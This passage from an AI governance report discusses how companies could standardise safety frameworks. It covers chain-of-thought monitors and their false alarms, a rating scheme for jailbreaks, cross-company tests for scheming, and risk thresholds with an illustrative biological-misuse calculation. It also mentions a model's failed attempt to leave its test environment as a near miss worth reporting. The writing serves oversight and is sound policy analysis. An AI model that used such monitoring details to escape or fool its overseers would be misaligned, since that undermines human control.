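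Many monitors depend on the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers. *Monitor AI's Decision-Making Black Box* (Crouse, 2025) reports that in July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions warned that this source of information might be fragile. They recommended standard measures of monitorability. In September 2026, Pachocki argued that confidence in monitoring would increasingly determine the pace of AI progress, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

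OpenAI's November proposal does not yet provide such a measure. Pachocki gives a successor to chain-of-thought monitors as an example of a suitable milestone, but according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), he does not define it or say who would verify it. He also has not set a value or date for the first limit.

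A detection rate alone would not be enough to compare companies' monitors. Suppose testers hide ten examples of sabotage among 1,000 records of a model's work. Company A's and Company B's monitors both catch nine, a detection rate of 90%, but A's raises ten false alarms and B's raises 200. Company B's staff must check 209 alerts to find the nine real cases and may start to ignore them. The detection rate also depends on who wrote the examples, since crude sabotage is easier to catch than what a capable model might try.

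Outsiders would need unusual access to check the result. OpenAI hid the chain of thought of its o1-preview model from users, mainly to protect the reasoning from pressure that could make it less useful for monitoring. An assessor would need to see that reasoning and keep any findings out of training, since training on them could create the same pressure.

### A common rating for jailbreaks

The Frontier Model Forum has begun to standardise one measure of safeguards. Its draft Jailbreak Rating Framework scores each jailbreak from zero to three on four dimensions, then combines the scores into a rating from low to critical, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*.

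| Dimension | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gains nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer | The model is about as capable at cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards |
| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for only one action or target | It works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without a redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to guide the model | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
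| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The Forum is taking comments on version 1.0 until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then. It could already help companies discuss flaws in the same terms and decide which to fix first. However, it covers only cyberattacks, so it cannot be used to judge how well a company prevents biological misuse.

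It also rates one jailbreak at a time. Suppose Company A has a single critical jailbreak and fixes it within a day, while Company B leaves 30 moderate ones open for months. The ratings would not show which company's users were more likely to get dangerous help. To compare that, the companies would also have to report the same figures on how much effort testers spent, how many harmful requests the safeguards missed and how long repairs took. How well companies monitor misaligned models and protect model weights has to be measured separately.

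Capability gain, the most important dimension, is scored against a baseline that changes. A jailbreak might score two today but zero after a rival releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, even though the attacks it allows are just as harmful. The Forum cautions that a score of zero does not mean a jailbreak is harmless. A changing baseline makes sense for deciding which repairs are urgent, but if companies used the ratings to decide what risk was acceptable, their standards could slip as their rivals' did.

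### Shared tests or shared reports

A shared test protocol would set the choices that now produce different results: the tasks, the harness, the number of attempts, how to treat refusals and how to score cheating. Two companies could then compare their scores directly. But published tasks may end up in models' training data, and a protocol written for one generation of models may be too easy for the next.

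A less demanding option is to standardise how companies report their tests, so that they can keep their own tests but readers can see where the methods differ. STREAM is a reporting standard published in 2025, initially for chemical and biological tests. Developers who follow it explain what each evaluation measures, how they ran it and how the results affected their decisions. In the cheating example, if a company reported all three counts (40, 30 and 30), anyone could recalculate the success rate under a different rule.

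A standard reporting template would not make a weak test more informative. If a company gave its model one attempt and no tools, readers would learn this from the report but would still not know what the model could do with ten attempts and good tools. Developers may also need to withhold details of biological tests that could help someone build a weapon. It is easier to start with templates, but shared testing protocols matter most for results close to a threshold.

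### Companies testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety and misalignment tests on the other's publicly released models, and both published their findings. OpenAI wrote that its tests covered jailbreaks, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), scheming and whether models follow the right instructions when instructions conflict.

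Companies can separate differences between models from differences between tests by running their tests on each other's models. Suppose Company A's model scores 20% on Company A's test and 50% on Company B's, while Company B's model scores 30% and 60%. Company B's model scores ten points higher on both tests, and both models score 30 points higher on Company B's test. If each company had tested only its own model, the public would have seen scores of 20% and 60% and might have concluded that the models were very different.

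But the companies are competitors, so each might choose tests on which its own model does well. The 2025 exercise also covered only released models, as would the binding agreement the two companies have been negotiating. Cross-testing is a good way to calibrate tests, but it would have to include unreleased models to inform decisions about training or internal use.

### Government testers and the dispute over British access

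A government institute could test every company's models in the same way without competing with any of them. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, are the obvious candidates. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reporting protocols. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that OpenAI wants AI safety institutes and other technical bodies in several countries to work on shared benchmarks, with the United States in the lead.

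OpenAI has also published four priorities and seven principles for outside safety assessors. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is sensible for a jailbreak that others could copy. But a common standard would need a deadline, or a company could delay an unfavourable comparison for as long as the fix took.

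British testers have already had no access to one new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. In a letter published in September, the AI Security Institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to it, according to The Indian Express. Press reports then claimed that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete.

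Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, later announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list them all, so it is unclear from his statement whether the institute had regained access to Anthropic's newest model. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan warned that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

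If the reports are right, a developer willing to share a model with Britain could still come under pressure from its own government not to. Relying on CAISI alone would avoid that conflict but would leave other countries dependent on the US government's priorities. Two institutes could instead run the same protocol on the same model and compare their results. If the results agreed, either institute could test later models when the other had no access, and a company would not have to repeat the whole assessment in each country.

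## What a standardised framework would have to contain

A standardised framework would need common tests of how capable a model is, a limit on acceptable risk, and rules for what a company must do when a model exceeds that limit. Much of the text already exists in at least one of the three frameworks, but some of the most important parts are missing from all of them.

### How complete the existing frameworks are

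*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The study, done for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, gave firm promises higher scores than phrases like "we may consider".

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Median of the twelve | Best passages combined |
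|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 22% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 21% | 28% | 21% | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 41% | 38% | 27% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 12% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 20% | 18% | 54% |

The last column shows the highest score any company achieved on each criterion. A standard copied from the best existing passages would therefore score 54%, and someone would have to write the rest. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could improve their governance by adopting methods banks and nuclear operators have used for years. Risk analysis may be harder to improve, because the necessary methods may not exist yet for AI.

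The scores are better for finding gaps than for ranking companies. They measure what a company has written, so a company can score well for a threshold it has set far too high. The scores for Anthropic and Google DeepMind are also for older versions of their frameworks (2.2 and 3.0). SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), written at GovAI, puts more weight on whether a framework would work. Its rubric has seven criteria, each graded from A to F. Graders ask whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders could tell. They could answer through surveys, audits with access to confidential material, or Delphi studies, in which experts grade a framework, discuss their reasons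 and grade it again. The rubric depends heavily on judgement and offers no sample commitments, so it could be used to check a draft standard but not to write one.

The drafters could take a structure from existing international standards. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025), a study led from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares five companies' frameworks with documents such as ISO 31000, a general standard for risk management. It finds that the ISO standards define risk, require reasons for the chosen limits, and separate the managers who handle risk from the people who oversee them. The companies' frameworks have capability thresholds and outside testing, which the standards rarely cover. ISO also reviews its standards only every five years, which is too slow for AI. OpenAI has already begun to combine the two approaches in its Frontier Governance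 Framework, which draws on an ISO standard for managing AI.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable probability of a given amount of harm, whereas a capability threshold describes what a model can do. For example, a risk threshold might be that a model must not raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people by more than one in a million.

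The same capability can create very different risks. A model that explains how to grow a pathogen is more dangerous if thousands of people want to use it for an attack, if anyone can get access to it, or if hospitals are unprepared. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that many frameworks do not explicitly link capabilities to their possible real-world effects.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend using both kinds of threshold, in this order:

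1. Decide how much risk is acceptable.
2. Map the ways in which a model could lead to the harm.
3. Estimate the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back down.
4. Use that level as the capability threshold in everyday decisions, because testers can measure capability more reliably than risk.

The three companies mostly start at the second step. Their capability thresholds may be sensible, but because the companies never stated a risk limit, nobody can check whether the thresholds keep risk low enough.

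### Why other hazardous industries use numbers

In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, an operator has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

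Numerical risk limits make it harder for a company to decide, after seeing its test results, that whatever risk it found is acceptable. They also let a regulator compare different dangers in the same unit, and they leave the company free to choose the cheapest way to meet the limits.

However, regulators do not share a single risk threshold that a framework could copy. Koessler and colleagues report that the yearly probability regulators accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Some regulators set their thresholds by looking at risks people already accept, such as driving, and many copy the threshold from another industry. Few seem to have weighed costs and benefits systematically.

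The number also depends on which risks it covers. US rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic releases and blast. The industry replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. An AI standard with separate limits for biological attacks and cyberattacks would likewise need to make each one stricter than a single limit for everything.

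Aviation has good statistics for checking its estimates, but AI developers have few past disasters to learn from, so they would have to rely mostly on models and expert judgement.

### The ten parts

In *Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks*, Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson divide a framework into risk identification and assessment, mitigation, and governance. The table breaks these areas into ten parts.

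| Part | Best starting text | Missing from all three frameworks | Uniform or left to each company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat models and definitions | OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a danger | A regular search for unknown dangers | Uniform list; companies may add to it |
| Risk tolerance | OpenAI's figures for severe harm | An acceptable probability | Uniform |
| Capability thresholds | OpenAI for weapons and cyberattacks, Anthropic for AI research and sabotage, Google DeepMind for manipulation | A calculation that links each threshold to a risk tolerance | Uniform |
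| Test protocols | OpenAI's rules on elicitation | Fixed rules on attempts, tools and cheating | Uniform core; companies may add tests |
| Sufficient safeguards | OpenAI's Safeguards Report | A maximum failure rate | Uniform result; companies choose the methods |
| Internal use | Google DeepMind's approval of high-risk internal uses | Rules for containing a model during dangerous tests | Uniform minimum |
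| Halting | OpenAI's rule for Critical models | When to withdraw a released model, and who outside the company must approve a restart | Uniform trigger |
| External review | Anthropic's process for reviewing Risk Reports | Automatic review of every model that crosses a threshold | Uniform |
| Incident reporting | None; the New York and California laws are better models | A fixed deadline and a duty to report near misses | Uniform |
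| Revision | Anthropic's change log and published reasons | An outside check before a company weakens a rule | Uniform procedure |

#### Dangers, tolerance and thresholds

Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on commitment to looking for unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10%. OpenAI's beta framework had a workstream for this, so the company could restore its old text. The best published descriptions of known dangers come from companies other than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta gives scenarios such as an automated attack that takes over a well-protected corporate network, and xAI sets out five steps in making a biological or chemical weapon with AI. A standard should include descriptions like these, without details that would help an attacker, so that companies test for the same dangers.

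OpenAI gives figures for severe harm but does not say what probability of that harm it would accept. No company in SaferAI's study set a risk tolerance that combined severity and probability. The tolerance should be the same for every company because the people at risk are the same whichever company's model causes the harm. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set it.

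*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) usefully suggests that a threshold should be worded so that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. Google DeepMind's threshold for accelerating AI research came closer to this in version 2.0, which gave the example of doubling the pace of 2020 to 2024. Later versions refer only to "historical rates". For weapons, Microsoft's framework, which METR quotes, improves on OpenAI's by covering delivery as well as development. It also distinguishes how much a model helps people with different levels of training.

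#### Tests and safeguards

OpenAI scored 90% for explaining how it draws out a model's full abilities, the highest score of any company. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework scored 100% for timing because it tied evaluations to both the calendar and increases in computing power. A standard could combine OpenAI's explanation of its methods with Anthropic's timing rules, then add common rules for scoring.

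No company scored above 10% for setting a measurable limit on how often its safeguards against misuse may fail. Such a limit may be the most useful number to add, since it would turn OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" into something an auditor could test. The standard should not prescribe particular filters, because they may soon be out of date.

Measures against loss of control are harder to standardise. The companies' median score for these measures was 6%, and even the better frameworks mostly describe aims or research. A standard could require companies to disclose their evidence on alignment and monitoring, but it could not yet credibly specify which measures are sufficient.

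#### Internal use and halting

Rules for internal use should apply before a company gives a model a dangerous task, including during an evaluation. They should cover how the test is isolated, how it is monitored live and which named person can stop it. Each company can organise this in its own way, because a laboratory that only makes AI has a different structure from a division of Google.

Ziosi and colleagues recommend naming the possible decisions in advance, such as going ahead, adding safeguards, withholding a release or stopping development. OpenAI's rule for Critical models does this best, but it does not cover withdrawing a model that is already public. The standard should also require regular safety drills, such as those NVIDIA promises, to test whether a company can stop a model as quickly as it claims.

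#### Outside review, incidents and changes

None of the twelve companies had promised to let outside assessors publish their findings without interference. Anthropic has since moved closer to this, although it kept the right to redact METR's review. A standard could let a company remove dangerous technical details and trade secrets, while an independent person checks that the cuts do not change the conclusion. The standard should also specify when a review must start, so that a company cannot skip inconvenient reviews. OpenAI credits testing by the American and British government institutes with concrete improvements to its systems, so companies may benefit from such reviews.

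Incident reports should include near misses, such as a model's failed attempt to leave its test environment. These reports would warn other companies and supply some of the data that risk estimates now lack.

A standardised framework needs firm rules for revision, because companies can weaken a framework without drawing attention to it. Between versions 2.0 and 3.0, Google DeepMind replaced three named review councils with an "appropriate governance function" and changed "will" to "may" in a statement about updating its safety cases. The company may have had good reasons, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification. Anthropic explained its February 2026 rewrite at length, so people could at least dispute its reasons. A common procedure could require companies to label each change as strengthening, weakening or neutral, and to get an outside opinion before a weakening change takes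 effect.

### An illustrative entry for biological misuse

This is how one entry in the standard might look. It is an illustration, and all of its numbers are invented.

| Part | Illustrative text |
|---|---|
| Threat model | A small group with undergraduate science training tries to make and release a known pathogen. A successful attack kills 10,000 people |
| Risk tolerance | The model may add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an attack each year |
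| Capability threshold | With safeguards off, the model clearly improves novices' performance at any stage of the attack compared with the tools of 2021, or the developer cannot rule this out |
| Test | 200 volunteers with science degrees attempt harmless versions of five stages, from planning to release. Half of them, chosen at random, use the model and its best tools; the rest use the tools of 2021 |
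| Safeguards | At most 0.5% of such groups get the dangerous help they need |
| Outside check | Independent assessors supervise the trial, attack the safeguards themselves and publish their conclusion |
| Halt rule | No release, and no access for staff outside the safety team, until the safeguards meet the limit. If they later fall short, the company blocks the dangerous help within 24 hours or withdraws the model. If it cannot protect the weights, it stops training more capable models |

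The death toll matches Alaga and colleagues' threshold for a catastrophic risk. The tolerance is lenient by the standards of other industries. British regulators, for example, treat a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for accidents that kill 1,000 people during the transport of dangerous substances.

#### From attempts to expected deaths

Suppose 20 groups attempt such an attack each year, and all try to use the model. Each has a 0.01% chance of success without it and a 0.11% chance with its full help. Despite the safeguards, 1% of the groups get that help.

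| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Added chance of success for a group that gets full help | 0.11% − 0.01% | 0.1 percentage points |
| Added attacks a year without safeguards | 20 × 0.001 | 0.02, or one in 50 years |
| Added attacks a year with safeguards | 0.02 × 0.01 | 0.0002, or one in 5,000 years |
| Added expected deaths a year | 0.0002 × 10,000 | 2 |

The tolerance is 0.0001 added attacks a year, or one expected death, so the company cannot release the model until it halves the failure rate of its safeguards from 1% to 0.5%. The limit in the entry comes from this calculation.

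The trial could not directly measure success rates as low as 0.01% and 0.11%, because with 100 volunteers in each half, probably nobody would complete the whole process. But it could measure each stage separately. If the five stages are equally difficult and independent, a 0.01% chance of overall success means about a 16% chance at each stage, and 0.11% means about 26%. A fairly modest improvement at each stage therefore makes the whole attack 11 times more likely to succeed.

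Checking the safeguards would also take a lot of work. To be 95% confident that the safeguards fail for no more than 0.5% of groups, assessors would need about 600 independent attempts to defeat them, all of which fail. Assessors could instead test two layers separately. If filters stop 95% of groups and monitors catch 90% of the rest in time, 0.5% get through. This assumes that groups that beat the filters are no better than average at avoiding the monitors, which is risky.

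#### If the number of attempts is wrong

The number of attempts is the least certain input, because no test of a model can reveal it. The table varies only this input.

| Attempts a year | Added attacks if safeguards fail for 1% of groups | Within the tolerance? | Highest failure rate allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One in 50,000 years | Yes | 5% |
| 20 | One in 5,000 years | No | 0.5% |
| 200 | One in 500 years | No | 0.05% |

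A hundredfold difference in this one estimate changes the risk a hundredfold. A company that wanted to release the model could lower its estimate from 20 attempts to 10, and the model would narrowly pass.

The calculation also assumes that the model does not encourage more people to try. If its release doubled the number of groups from 20 to 40, the total would rise from 0.002 attacks a year without the model to 0.0044 with it. That increase of 0.0024 is 12 times the earlier result. Most of it would come from new groups that the safeguards deny help but that still have a small chance of succeeding without help, so better filters would do little to reduce the increase.

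Governments should therefore supply the number of attempts. Their intelligence services know more than developers do about who wants to carry out an attack. Even if the number is wrong, every company would use the same one, so differences between their results would come from their models and safeguards.

### Do the numbers give false precision?

One reasonable objection is that "two expected deaths a year" sounds like a measurement but is a chain of guesses. Koessler and colleagues accept that risk estimates for AI are highly unreliable, and warn that companies could exploit the uncertainty to get the answer they want and make it look scientific.

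They reply that companies already accept some risk whenever they release a model. Under the assumptions above, a company that releases a model with safeguards that fail for 1% of groups has accepted one extra attack every 5,000 years, whether or not it writes this down. If the company publishes the number, other people can challenge it or ask why the company accepts more risk from cyberattacks than from biology.

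The reply makes a convincing case for stating a tolerance, but the estimate is still not accurate enough to decide a release. For now, Koessler and colleagues would let risk estimates inform decisions but not determine them. In the example, that means publishing the whole range, from one attack in 50,000 years to one in 500, and using it to choose a limit for safeguards. The company would then have to meet that limit even if new estimates suggested a smaller danger, and assessors could test whether it did. To make the estimates harder to manipulate, different experts could assess each stage of the attack without knowing what total would allow a release.

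### A floor or full uniformity?

A minimum floor sets requirements that every company must meet and may exceed, while full uniformity means they all use the same thresholds, tests, safeguards and procedures.

Uniformity makes comparison easy and saves auditors from learning a new system at each company. But it risks locking in one approach too early, which GovAI also warns against. SaferAI's results support the warning, since on 16 of its 65 criteria the highest score came from a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. If the leading companies had imposed one text on everybody, some of those better practices might never have appeared. Smaller companies may, though, make bolder promises because they are less likely to have to keep them.

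A floor leaves more room for improvement. It also makes it easier to follow OpenAI's principle that obligations should be proportionate to a model's capabilities and risks, since a company with a weak model would not need every safeguard. But companies may do no more than the floor requires. Regular reviews could raise it as safeguards improve.

But a floor works only if everyone measures it the same way. Suppose one company counts how many dangerous requests get past its filters and reports a failure rate of 0.1%, a fifth of the 0.5% limit. If each group sends 100 requests, and each request has an independent 0.1% chance of success, about 9.5% of groups will get at least one answer. If one answer is enough to help them, the company is far above the limit. It is therefore best to standardise definitions and measurements, set a minimum for results, and let companies choose how to achieve them.

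The risk tolerance would also have to cover the whole industry, because a group that fails with one model can try another. If five companies offer equally dangerous models, and each independently stops all but 0.5% of groups, nearly 2.5% of groups will get help from at least one of them. Every company would meet the limit, yet together they would add almost five times the risk that the illustration allows. A standard would therefore have to divide the industry's tolerance among the companies, and tighten each company's limit as the number of dangerous models grows.
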